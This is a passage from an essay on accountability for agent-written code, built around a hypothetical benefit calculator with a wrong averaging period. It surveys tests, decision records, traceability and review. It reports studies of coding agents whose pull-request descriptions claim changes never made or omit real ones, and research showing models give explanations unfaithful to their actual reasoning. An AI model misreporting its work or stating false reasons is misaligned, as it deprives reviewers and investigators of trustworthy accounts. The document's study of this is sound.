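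Of Martin's checks, mutation testing would have missed the error in the benefit calculator, while Gherkin tests could have caught it. In mutation testing, a tool makes small deliberate changes to a program and checks whether any test then fails. If the tool had changed the averaging period from twelve months to eleven, the agent's tests would have failed, because they assumed twelve. They would therefore have passed the check, even though twelve was wrong. Gherkin tests describe the expected behaviour in ordinary language, for example that a claimant who earned £1,500 a month for nine months and then £600 for three should receive £650. The policy lead could have written that sentence without seeing any code, and the calculator would have failed the test. But if the agent had written the Gherkin tests too, and nobody from the benefits office had read them, they would have been no better than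 its other tests.

Seemann's own reservation is that even with fewer defects, some will remain, and after a serious one a court will look for the person who signed off on the release, whoever or whatever wrote the code. An earlier post, ploeh blog's *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), gives the example of James Liang, an engineer who went to prison over the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Liang knowingly helped to cheat emissions tests, so his case is weak evidence of how a court would treat someone who releases a fault they never noticed.

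Balić thinks the interest in authorship is a passing phase. When a car fails, we examine the manufacturer's processes and don't blame the worker on the assembly line. Balić argues that whoever operates a system should likewise answer for what it does, and should support it with proofs, tests and monitoring. Records of who or what wrote each part would help investigators but would not settle blame. This argument is persuasive about compensation, since an underpaid claimant has no reason to care who wrote the code. But Balić also expects people to write the specifications that agents must satisfy, and the city's specification left out the three-month rule.

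At the other extreme, Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, holds that nobody can be responsible for what they don't understand. He says people can skip reading the code only for personal tools, trial versions, throwaway automation and software meant to do harm. For everything else, he says the effort put into reading should grow with the number of people a failure could hurt and the time it would take to notice one.

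This is a sensible rule for deciding when to release software, and a benefit calculator whose fault stayed hidden for seven months would need a great deal of effort. But it is wrong as a claim about responsibility, because the head of the benefits service is answerable to the council without understanding the code, and an engineer shouldn't be able to escape blame by not opening the file.

Martin and Ewerlöf disagree less than they appear to if the aim is to understand the choices that affect people. Reading code is one way to understand those choices, but for a housing benefit, writing examples with the policy lead would probably have been better.

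### Proofs that an author must explain

Theoretical computer scientists, whose papers consist largely of mathematical proofs, have had the same difficulty. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, observes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee lets authors use AI, but it makes every submission public under its authors' names, limits each author to five submissions, and requires a video in which an author explains the work.

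The committee has therefore largely stopped asking who produced the text, and instead asks authors to understand it and vouch for it. It asks this even though a computer can sometimes check a proof completely, which is a much stronger guarantee than Martin's tests could provide. Mathematicians also read a proof to learn why the theorem is true, and they expect its author to be able to tell them. Similarly, a claimant who asks about her rent needs an explanation as well as a correct figure, because without the explanation she could not challenge the next figure.

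A video is fairly weak evidence of understanding, because an author can rehearse a script that an AI model wrote and nobody can interrupt with a question. The requirement hasn't kept submissions down either. By November 2026 the conference's public list held 1,665, about twice as many as in recent years. A live explanation would be harder to fake, and a city has few enough releases to require one for each. Before the calculator went live, the city could have required the engineer to explain to the policy lead how it arrived at one claimant's payment. To prepare, the engineer would have had to find the averaging period in the code, and the policy lead would have recognised it as wrong.

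## Design rationale: recording why a system is as it is

An engineer can explain a payment aloud, but whoever changes the calculator three years later, perhaps after the engineer and the policy lead have both left, will need the explanation in writing. Design rationale means the reasons for a design choice, including the alternatives rejected and the assumptions made. Code rarely contains it. For example, the line that divides by twelve doesn't show whether anyone considered dividing by three.

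### From issues to decision records

In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed one of the first methods for recording rationale. They intended it for public planning, where many people argue over a problem for months. In their issue-based information system, participants wrote down each question as an issue, the possible answers as positions, and the arguments for and against each position. Someone who joined late could then follow how the group had reached its answer.

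Around 1990, Allan MacLean and colleagues developed a tidier notation called "questions, options, criteria". For the calculator, the question would be how many months of income to average, and the options might be one, three and twelve. The criteria might include following the regulations, responding quickly when someone loses work, and keeping payments steady. MacLean and colleagues wanted designers to construct a clear account of the choice alongside the product, rather than a history of the discussion, even if the discussion had been muddled.

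The architecture decision record, a short text file kept with the code, is the form that caught on among programmers. The 2005 template by Tyree and Akerman, which *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) lists among the early ones, covers the rationale, assumptions and consequences, and a completed record takes a page or two. Michael Nygard's 2011 template takes three to five short paragraphs under the headings of status, context, decision and consequences. In *One Size Fits All?*, Nogueira, Silva and Conte (2026) had 33 software engineering students try Nygard's template and a more detailed one called MADR, and Nygard's scored better overall. One drawback of its brevity is that it has no separate heading for assumptions, and in the housing case the assumption would have been the most useful thing to write down.

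### Why few people kept them

Almost everyone recommends recording design rationale, but few organisations do it. Nogueira and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 open-source projects which found that developers rarely recorded the reasons for a system's structure. Falessi, Capilla and Cantone, in *Value-Based Design Decision Rationale Documentation*, blame this on methods that make developers write down everything that might help later users.

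A developer might refuse to record the reasons for design choices because the benefit goes mostly to other people. Suppose a programmer spends twenty minutes recording each of 100 choices, or about 33 hours in all. Later programmers need only five of those records, though nobody could have known which five at the time, and each one saves them an eight-hour day. The organisation comes out seven hours ahead, but the programmer who wrote them has lost most of a working week and may have left before anyone benefits.

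Records of design rationale seem to help the people who read them, though the direct evidence is thin. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers asked 17 people from industry and universities to work out realistic changes to two complex real-time systems. On one system, people who had a document explaining the design were faster and made fewer mistakes. The results for the other system were inconclusive. The document was retrospective, so rationale written after the fact can apparently still be useful.

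People also need less design rationale than the fuller templates include. In *The value of design rationale information*, Falessi, Briand and colleagues (2013) ran two experiments with 75 master's students to see which items of rationale they needed for different tasks. Keeping only the items needed at least half the time cut the documentation by about half. This would help because they consider full documentation too much work to write, maintain or even read. But a rarely needed item can still be the one that matters for a particular task, and an average over many tasks won't identify it.

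### A record for the averaging period

Here is a complete record of the choice the agent made, as a careful designer might have written it before release.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | Housing benefit depends on monthly income, which varies a great deal for some claimants. The instructions give no period for averaging it. |
| Options | The last month, the last three months or the last twelve months. |
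| Decision | Average irregular income over the last twelve months. |
| Reasons | A long period evens out seasonal work and keeps payments steady. |
| Assumptions | The benefit regulations do not set a period. Nobody has checked this. |
| Owner | The policy lead. |
| Condition for review | Review before release, and again if the regulations change or a claimant whose income has just fallen disputes a payment. |

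The line about assumptions would have exposed the error. An engineer with no training in benefit law could have checked it against the regulations. The policy lead would have objected to the decision line too, but only someone who already knew the three-month rule could have seen that the decision was wrong.

The line giving the reasons might have done harm by itself, because evening out seasonal work is a sensible aim and a busy reader who saw only that line would probably have felt reassured.

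But nobody at the city would have written this record, because nobody there noticed that a choice was being made. *GADR* (2026), which is about extracting decision records from meetings, describes a similar problem among inexperienced designers, who tend to pick a technology they have used before without recognizing, even as they discuss it, that they are making a decision. A better template wouldn't help them, because they would have no reason to open it.

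One remedy is to have the agent ask the programmer about design decisions. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming assistant that revives "questions, options, criteria". When the programmer enters a goal, Aporia asks yes-or-no questions about the design and gives arguments for each answer. It keeps the answers in an editable list and writes tests for each one. The paper's example is a program for managing academic conferences. An ordinary agent might propose, somewhere in a long plan, to hide reviewers' names from authors. The programmer might accept the plan without noticing that the agent could also have hidden authors' names from reviewers.

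Kasibatla and colleagues had fourteen programmers add features to existing code with Aporia and with an ordinary planning agent. The programmers' understanding matched the finished code more closely when they used Aporia. The study was small, but it tested the right thing because it compared what people believed about a program with what the program did.

Aporia might have asked the engineer whether to average irregular income over twelve months. The engineer, seeing a reasonable argument about seasonal work, might well have clicked "yes". The question would have helped only if it had reached the policy lead. People will also answer only so many questions with care. In early trials, too many at once overwhelmed the participants, so the researchers had Aporia show five at a time. A benefit calculator could raise dozens of questions, and the one about the averaging period might look no more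 important than one about the format of a date.

Agents can also copy an unrecorded choice into new code. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to make small additions to a program, each with two acceptable ways to write it. When there was no existing code to copy, all four agents preferred the same way. When the existing code consistently used the other, they followed it in 359 of 360 trials. The agents had instructions to follow the project's conventions, and the choices were minor, such as whether to send an ID as a number or as text. Still, if the city asked an agent to add another income-related benefit to the calculator, the agent would quite likely reuse the twelve-month average, and without a record it couldn't tell whether that average was a deliberate policy or an accident.

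Rules that nobody has written down can also disappear. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moved an old program to newer technology. The agent carried over the rules stated outright in the old code but missed some that depended on optional settings, including one that stopped users from deleting certain codes. A city that corrected its calculator without recording why could lose the correction in the same way at the next rewrite.

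### What changes when agents do the writing

Agents remove the oldest obstacle to recording rationale, which is the time it takes to write. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) compared commits by agents and people in the same open-source repositories. The median commit message was 73 words long for Claude Code and 10 for people. An agent could write the 100 records in the earlier example in minutes. Most of the work now falls to the reader, who has to find the one doubtful assumption among 100 fluent records.

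It is less clear how often these messages give reasons. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for more informative commit messages, says that an agent typically just summarises the diff, which the reader already has. But in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) used a trained classifier to check 2,823 commit messages by agents and found that 70.4% stated both what had changed and why. They cite earlier research in which about 44% of messages lacked one or the other, so agents may do better than people, although the samples are not really comparable.

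The agents also differed widely. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, applied the same classifier to a wider range of work. Averaged across task types, 68% of Claude's messages contained both elements, compared with 32% of Codex's. Yet projects accepted Codex's pull requests most often, which suggests that many reviewers did not insist on a reason. Both studies used data ending in August 2025, so the figures for particular agents are out of date.

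A classifier of this kind checks whether a message includes a reason, and it counts false or empty reasons as well as true ones. A message might read, "Average irregular income so that payments stay steady." That gives a purpose but doesn't explain why the averaging period should be twelve months. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), which examined how developers modify reusable instructions for agents, found that their commit messages recorded what a change would accomplish more often than why anyone needed it.

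Some descriptions that agents write for their pull requests do not match the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 pull requests by agents and flagged 406 (1.7%) as serious mismatches. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Of 432 partial or complete mismatches that the researchers sorted by type, 45.4% described changes the agent never made, and 22.0% left out significant changes it had made. Projects merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Reviewers may have caught many of the mismatches, or the flagged work may have been unfinished.

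The true rate of mismatches is probably higher than 1.7%. When Gong and colleagues tested their method on 600 pull requests they had checked by hand, it found only about 55% of the clear mismatches. The method also looks for fairly crude signs: whether the description is long enough for the amount of code, whether the types of file it mentions were changed, and whether its wording suits the type of task. If the agent had described the calculator as averaging irregular income "in line with the benefit rules", the description would have passed all three checks.

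Good presentation may make such a sentence more persuasive, and an agent can present a false explanation as neatly as a true one. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers responded sooner to pull requests with better-organised descriptions, but the researchers warn that those pull requests may have contained simpler or better code.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

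An agent can write a reason for a choice without knowing how the choice was made. *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (2026) describes a tool that drafts commit messages from the diff alone. Its designers acknowledge that nobody can fully recover a developer's intent from the diff, so the tool first infers the most plausible intent and later refines it using the project's reported issues. For the choice of twelve months, the tool might suggest seasonal work as the reason, and a reader could not tell this guess from a recollection.

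It is safer to look for evidence before writing the rationale. The tool in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) first finds the sentences in a project's documents that support each part of the rationale, then writes a summary. If the city had used such a tool, the tool would presumably have found nothing to support the figure of twelve months. Knowing that would have helped the engineer more than a well-written paragraph.

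The agent that wrote the code is better placed to write the record, because it can do so while its plan and the files it read are still available to it. Even then, the stated reasoning may differ from what produced the choice. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to answer (A), even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that supported the answer but hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

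Those models were far weaker than today's, but researchers have since found the same problem in models that reason at length before they answer. These findings don't show that coding agents routinely give false reasons for their choices. A city should keep the log of an agent's work as evidence of why the agent made its choices, but the log may be incomplete even if everything in it is true.

People have the same weakness. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was best, not knowing that the pairs were identical. They tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position. A human programmer who typed "12" out of habit might also come up with the argument about seasonal work afterwards, and sincerely believe it.

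### Explaining a choice and justifying it

An explaining reason is why a choice was made, while a justifying reason is why the choice was a good one. The agent may have chosen twelve months because it had learned from income calculations that mostly covered a year, which would explain the choice without justifying it. The argument about seasonal work might partly justify twelve months if the regulations didn't specify the period, but it may not have influenced the agent's choice. Veluwenkamp's distinction between motivating and normative reasons is similar, except that an explaining reason can be something the chooser never had in mind.

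The reasons in a decision record can be justifications or explanations, and the heading "Reasons" doesn't specify which to give. MacLean and colleagues mainly wanted justifications, whereas a log of the agent's session is closer to an explanation. Even where the law requires a developer to document design choices, a reader should check which kind of reason the document contains.

The underpaid claimant needs a justification. If the regulations had required twelve months, the city could have answered her by showing her the rule, even if the agent had chosen that number out of habit. The investigator needs an explanation of how the agent went wrong, because that determines what else the city must recheck. A persuasive paragraph about seasonal work wouldn't help with that, and might lead the investigator to stop looking.

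An investigator can test an agent's explanations in a way that is impossible with a person. Zhu and colleagues learned what guided their agents by changing one thing at a time, such as the existing code or the instructions, and running the task again on a fresh copy. The city could rerun its task with the original instructions and a copy of the regulations altered to say six months. If the agent still chose twelve months in all twenty runs, it would be hard to believe that it had taken the number from the regulations. The test shows how the agent tends to behave but can't establish what happened in the original session. It also becomes impossible once the vendor withdraws the model.

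### Adopting an agent's reasons

Suppose the engineer had read the record in the table, thought about it and agreed that twelve months was best. It is debatable whether the engineer's reasons would then have been their own or only taken from the record.

People rarely invent the reasons they act on. A judge may adopt an argument from a lawyer's brief, and a doctor may follow a guideline that other people wrote. We still regard the ruling as the judge's and the treatment as the doctor's, provided they understand and can defend the reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise require a person to understand and endorse an idea, but not to have thought of it first.

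A further point on this side is that the engineer decided to release the calculator, and the release is what affected claimants. If the argument about seasonal work convinced the engineer, it explains the release, whatever led the agent to write it. On this view, it hardly matters whether the agent's stated reasons for choosing twelve months were its real ones.

The objection is that the engineer began with a finished answer and a fluent case for it. The agent could have written an equally fluent case for six months, and the engineer might have agreed with that too. If so, the engineer's agreement depended on which case the agent presented and hardly at all on the merits of the choice. This worry is realistic, because in experiments Green cites, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Someone who has only accepted an argument may also be unable to answer a claimant's question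 that the argument doesn't cover, whereas a programmer with what Naur called a theory of the program could work out an answer.

Both arguments are right about some cases, depending on whether the person could have caught a bad justification. An engineer who checked the assumption against the regulations would have found the three-month rule and rejected the agent's justification. If the regulations had left the period open, that engineer could fairly have claimed the justification as their own. An engineer who asked only whether the paragraph sounded sensible would have accepted it. To get a rough idea of which kind an engineer is, one could ask them what the best alternative was and what fact would change their mind.

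An engineer who has properly adopted a justification can answer the claimant, but still knows no more about why the agent chose twelve months. If the justification later fails, the investigator has to start with the log.

Whether people decide before or after seeing an agent's answer probably matters too, as it did with algorithms' suggestions in the research Green cites. The city could have had the agent list the questions it had settled but withhold its answers until the policy lead had written down their own answers. Asked how to average irregular income, the policy lead would have written "three months".

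## Traceability: linking a system to people and decisions

Traceability is the existence of records that link a part of a system to the requirements, decisions, people and tools behind it. An underpaid claimant has only a letter with a figure in it, and an investigator may have to search the logs of hundreds of sessions to find the relevant one. With good enough records, the investigator can trace the figure to the session that produced the faulty line of code.

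In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll says records should connect how a system worked with how and why people created it, so that a reader can see why it behaves as it does. The records should also show what people understood about its operation.

Requirements tracing is an older and narrower practice. Engineers link each written requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it. In *Tracybot*, Khval, Albu and colleagues (2026) mention that tracing helps engineers work out what a change will affect and find requirements that nobody has covered. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) quotes a definition of traceability as the degree to which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". The line that divides by twelve would have low traceability by that definition, because no requirement called for it.

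Requirements tracing could have caught the fault before release. Someone looking for the code that met each of the city's regulations would have found that the code for the three-month rule averaged over twelve months. This works only if the person compares the rule with the code. Someone in a hurry might have linked them because both involved averaging, and a false link is worse than a missing one because it makes the rule look covered.

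### Working backwards from one payment

A full record is a graph in which each point is a thing or an event, such as a test or a release, with links back to whatever it came from. An investigator starts at one point and follows the links.

An investigator can trace the error that gave the claimant £312.50 instead of £650. The date of her payment identifies the release in use that day, and the release identifies the pull request. Repeating her calculation by hand reveals the line that divides by twelve. The pull request also links to the agent's run and its instructions, which give no averaging period. The investigator can't trace the twelve back any further, because it entered the system during the run. The records also show that the same engineer wrote the instructions and approved the result.

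| Record | What the city can learn from it | What it loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Whom the calculator underpaid, when, and on what figures | A starting point for the search |
| Release | Which version was in use that day | Assurance that it is examining the right code |
| Approval | Who let the change through | Someone to question |
| Review | Another agent raised no objection | Any way to tell whether a person also looked |
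| Tests | The agent wrote them in the same run as the code | A reason to distrust the passing result |
| Code change | Which line is wrong, and what else changed with it | A short list of places to look |
| Agent run | Whether the agent opened the regulations | The difference between a missed rule and a misread one |
| Model version and tools | Which agent to rerun | The chance to repeat the task, or to find other work by the same version |
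| Instruction | Nobody specified a period | The difference between the agent's choice and the city's |
| Requirement | The rule is three months | Proof that twelve is wrong |

The more links a path has, the more likely it is to break. If the city keeps each link 95% of the time and losses are independent, a nine-link path stays complete only about 63% of the time.

Even a complete chain of links may miss the most important decision, which was to have one engineer both write the instructions and approve the result. Somebody probably made that decision in a meeting or an email, and nothing in the repository links to it, so an investigator who only follows the links will identify the engineer as the person responsible.

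Treude suggests assigning responsibility separately for starting a task, approving the plan, carrying out the change, and merging or releasing it. Teams would record who was responsible for each event as part of ordinary work, so nobody would have to infer it after a failure. At the city, the entry for approving the plan would have been blank, and someone might have noticed before the calculator went live. The city could also record who assigned the people to each job.

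### Why version history answers a different question

Most programmers keep their code's history in a system called Git. Its "blame" command shows which commit last changed each line and under whose name. If a colleague had tidied the layout of the calculator's code in its third month, the command could show that colleague's name for the line that divides by twelve. Git was not designed to record who chose the number, which is what the investigator wants to know.

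The name on a commit is also weak evidence of who made it. Mockus (2026) explains in *Claimed or Attested?* that the author field is free text. A digital signature is better evidence because it ties the commit to a secret key, but only 17.59% of the 5.87 billion commits in his collection had one. Many of those signatures came from platforms. One GitHub key, which signs changes people make through the website, covers more than 30 million author names. Only 0.74% of authors had commits signed with what appeared to be a personal key. Even a personal signature shows only that some person or program could use the key, and an agent working on the engineer's computer may well be able to.

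Agents make the names even less informative. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 commits by Anthropic's agent Claude Code in data up to autumn 2025. A search for the agent's own account would have found 3.3% of them. Most of the others had a mark in the commit message. The total is a minimum because some agents work under a developer's name and leave no mark.

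Products also differ in whose name they show. Farrag and Saber report that GitHub's Copilot agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who assigned the task as co-author, while Claude Code posts replies to reviewers under the person's own account, with a label in the text. An investigator therefore has to know which product was in use to interpret the name on a commit or reply.

Some records also expire. According to Farrag and Saber, GitHub's audit log keeps a submitted review's entry for 180 days. The city discovered the underpayments after seven months, so the entry would have disappeared about a month earlier, though the merge would still be in the repository.

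### Four kinds of record in use in 2026

**Prompts and instructions kept as project documents** are the simplest record. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined 22,854 popular and active repositories in October 2026 and analysed standing instructions from 5,998 of them, just over a quarter. Because Git keeps old versions of these files, they show what the standing instructions were on a given date. They don't establish whether the agent followed those instructions, and they rarely include the request for a particular task.

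Some teams therefore save a specification for each task and name it in the commit. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, checked whether each specification was in the repository before the code that cited it. This check is sensible because a specification committed with the code may describe what the agent happened to build.

**Machine-readable attribution** records which lines came from an agent. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format published in January, links code to the model and conversation behind it. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the format's supporters, but in April an *Agent Trace* entry (2026) by the consultancy Thoughtworks reported only early interest from teams. Git AI, a tool now owned by OpenAI, attaches a note to each commit listing the line numbers of the code from each session.

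Such a note proves that the tool recorded those lines coming out of that session. It can get lost, since Git doesn't copy notes by default when someone copies a repository. Later edits are a harder problem. Khval and colleagues built a tool that links lines to prompts, and a later paper on it, *Tracybot* (2026), describes how it compares the old and new versions of a block that a developer has edited. The tool uses BLEU, a score based on the short runs of words the two versions share. If the score is above 0.75, the tool still attributes the block to the agent.

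That is reasonable for a renamed variable. But if the engineer had changed twelve to three in a block of 40 words and symbols, the score would be about 0.93, and the tool would attribute the new number to the agent. The engineer would have chosen that number, and it could greatly change someone's rent.

**Signed build records** are statements, signed by a build service, that a particular program file was built from particular source code. They prove that the build ran and under what identity, but Farrag and Saber note that they don't prove a person reviewed the change. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 20 platforms for building and releasing software and found that none produced these records by default, though six offered them as an option. Thirteen recorded approvals by default.

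Turning the option on isn't always enough. Azarang examined 15 open-source projects chosen because they had adopted signing tools. An outsider could verify the releases of five from end to end. Two fell short, and the public evidence didn't settle the other eight, mostly because their releases contained only source code. Azarang also describes a company whose automated process authorised a release based on fourteen records, even though the field identifying what had been tested was blank in all of them.

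Platforms are also poor at identifying AI systems exactly. A digest is a fingerprint computed from a thing's contents, so it changes whenever they do. Azarang examined 47 platforms, including 27 for AI models and agents, and found none that by default recorded a digest covering a system's model version, instructions and tools together. Sixteen kept numbered versions, but a number can stay the same while something it refers to changes. The lack of an exact record would matter to the city mainly if it wanted to rerun the agent that wrote the calculator.

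**Agent logs** record what the agent did, including the files it opened and the commands it ran. They are the best evidence about the missing three-month rule. If a complete log shows that the agent never opened the regulations, the investigator can rule out a misreading without relying on the agent's written explanation.

Logs fail when they are incomplete or when people read only a summary. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project that linked session logs to development tasks and found that AI-written summaries shortened or obscured the agent's decisions. The project treats the person directing the agent as the author, and its quality standard requires someone else to verify the work. Under that rule, the city's engineer could not have approved the calculator.

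An organisation could also alter its own logs. TRACE, a specification separate from Agent Trace, addresses this by using a computer's hardware to authenticate records of what an agent did. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* reports nearly 135,000 downloads in the ten weeks after TRACE's introduction in June 2026. The downloads show interest, but they are a poor measure of how many organisations keep such records, because automated systems download packages too.

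### Detecting AI-written code afterwards

If nobody kept a record, an investigator might try to identify an agent by the style of its work. *From AI Coding Agents to Engineering Provenance and Human Responsibility* (2026) describes a study by Taher Ghaleb of 33,580 pull requests from five agents. A classifier identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%, which combines how often its labels were right with how many of each agent's pull requests it found. Khval and colleagues cite another study, by Bisztray and colleagues, in which a program matched wholly AI-written code to the model that wrote it with up to 97.56% accuracy.

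Both studies used only work known to come from AI and tested whether the system that produced it could be identified. They did not measure how well a program can distinguish an agent's code from a person's. Some of the clues are also superficial. Ghaleb's classifier recognised OpenAI's Codex mainly by its multi-line commit messages, a format the company could quickly change.

Mixed authorship is a deeper problem. Suppose an agent writes a function, the engineer renames the variables and corrects a number, and a second agent reorganises the result. The function now mixes their styles and has no single author for a detector to identify. Most code that people maintain alongside agents will end up like this. Even with a perfect detector, the city would learn only that an agent wrote the twelve-month line, which is of little use in this case.

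### Planning for oversight before the code exists

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for deriving requirements for human oversight. An analyst first classifies a system by how much control people have over it and how well they can see what it is doing, which gives four patterns. The analyst then considers five human roles, such as operator, reviewer and auditor, and looks up the responsibility gap that each combination of pattern and role tends to produce. For example, a reviewer of a highly autonomous system may have to approve results they have no authority to change. The analyst writes a requirement to close each gap, perhaps that the reviewer must be able to block a release, and records how they derived it.

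The researchers tested the method on 24 people, 17 of them students. Each analysed one medical documentation system with an ordinary method and another with the new one. Participants thought the new method made it easier to follow the reasoning from the analysis to the finished requirement, with an average agreement of 4.08 out of 5. Two experts who didn't know which method had produced which document saw no such improvement. The experts gave the new method 3.71 and the ordinary method 3.79 for this quality, which the researchers call process traceability.

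That difference is too small to show that the new method was worse. The experts also rated the new documents higher, at 4.46 against 3.67, for showing how gaps, roles and requirements were connected. Mao and colleagues suggest that participants followed the steps in their heads but did not write all of them down. This seems plausible, and it suggests that a person who has just worked through an argument is badly placed to judge whether a stranger could reconstruct it from the written record. The study is limited by its student sample, and everyone appears to have used the ordinary method first, so practice may have improved the results for the new one.

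### What a full record costs

Prompts can contain private information. An engineer investigating a payment that looks wrong may paste a claimant's income and address into the conversation, and a system that keeps every prompt will keep those too. Git AI scans sessions, redacts them and stores them outside the code's history. This is prudent, but the redaction may miss something, and the links to the separate store will stop working if it is deleted.

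The records also make it easy to watch employees. Git AI offers companies dashboards with figures for each developer, and the people who evaluated Khval and colleagues' tool worried about micromanagement. Monitoring could also reduce understanding. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who asked the assistant to explain its code tended to learn more. An engineer who expects a manager to read the session may be reluctant to ask a basic question about benefit law that might have exposed the fault.

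Agents also produce more logs than anyone will read. If each agent run leaves 50 pages of log and an office merges 40 pull requests a week, it accumulates 2,000 pages a week. This hinders investigations less than it seems, because investigators can follow the links to the few pages that bear on one payment. The volume is a serious problem for prevention, because logs can't help stop a fault if nobody reads them before release.

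A city could keep the links permanently and the full logs for a few years, and open the logs only to investigate a fault or a complaint. That would protect employees from routine monitoring and keep the evidence for longer than the seven months this fault stayed hidden. Some private data would remain in storage, which is a drawback, but the claimant also has an interest in the evidence.

### A perfect record of someone who did not understand

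Suppose the city had kept every record in the table, complete and signed. The investigator could trace the claimant's letter to the engineer in minutes, but the engineer still couldn't explain the choice of twelve months. Even with perfect traceability, the tracing condition would fail if nobody in the chain had been in a position to understand that choice.

These records are mostly of events. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documentation they studied that records whether a user did the checking the vendor's terms require. The fields that GitHub's audit log lists for a submitted review don't distinguish an approval from a comment. Cursor's automations can approve changes under the account of whoever set them up, so an approval may be traced to someone who never opened the pull request.

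Azarang proposes a stricter use of records, in which a computer blocks any release that lacks a required link. This would stop a release that had no approval, or one that was approved before the supporting evidence existed. But Azarang says the check does not test whether the approver thought about the decision. A stricter check might just produce more approvals like the engineer's.

Keeping records is still a great improvement on having none. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes accountability as requiring identifiable people, a way to question them and the possibility of consequences, and records help with all three. An engineer who knows that an investigator can find them may also read more carefully. But being easy to find doesn't teach the engineer benefit law, and a city that spends its whole budget on records can't pay for the two days of study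 that might.

Records can contain the evidence of understanding that Kroll's definition requires, if someone produces it first. For example, the city could have stored the calculator's answers for a few claimants with the release, next to the payments the policy lead had worked out by hand for the same people.

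## Review: whether an approval is a judgement

If a release includes payments that the policy lead worked out by hand, those payments are evidence that somebody checked it. An approval alone is much weaker evidence, because a reviewer can approve code without forming any view of it. An approval is a judgement only if the reviewer would have withheld it had the code been wrong in a way that mattered. The city's engineer would have approved the calculator whether it averaged income over six, twelve or twenty-four months, so the approval was not a judgement about the averaging period.

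### What a reviewer needs

When does a person who oversees an AI system actually reduce its risks? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, answer that the person must meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including what they could do to reduce the risk.
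- **Self-control:** they can decide on any course of action open to them and follow through.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to do the job properly.

Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The conditions are about supervising AI systems, but they apply with little change to a reviewer of finished code.

The engineer formally had the power to refuse the merge. Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options from "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference. Refusing was a pseudo-option if the manager would have had a colleague approve the same code the next morning, but a real, though unattractive, option if the manager would only have complained about the delay. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw drones. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those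 with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. The result concerns how people felt, but it suggests that reviewers whose refusals never count may also lose their sense of understanding the decision.

The engineer clearly failed the condition about knowledge, because they did not know the three-month rule. Sterz and colleagues note that a person may need to know about norms as well as technology to assess some risks.

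Even someone who is awake and sober lacks the self-control that oversight needs if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Reading 2,300 lines of mostly correct arithmetic may be that dull, although an engineer reviewing code can take a break, unlike a driver in a moving car.

The engineer presumably wanted claimants to get the right amount. But the engineer had also written the instructions and had to deliver the program, so a review that found no problems was convenient. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a manager who must recruit the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness.

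The approval was not effective oversight, since failing any one condition rules that out. Sterz and colleagues add that a person is morally responsible if, and only if, they meet the first three conditions. Like the stricter reading of the tracing condition, this would excuse an engineer who never opened the file. The conditions work better as a test of whether a review protected anyone than as a test of who is responsible.

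### What the public record shows

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the recorded reviews of 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub repositories. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of them, and people had helped review only 15.9%. They also compared agents' work with people's in repositories that had both. The percentages below are shares of all the pull requests in each column.

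| | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, repositories with both | Human-written, repositories with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewed | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Only people reviewed | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both reviewed | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Any human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

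The figure of 61.4% is weak evidence that people accept agents' code without proper review. In the repositories where agents' and people's pull requests can be compared, agents' went without a recorded review slightly less often, and people took part in reviewing almost equal shares of the two. The overall figure is high because of the remaining repositories, where about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review and the study had no human-written ones for comparison.

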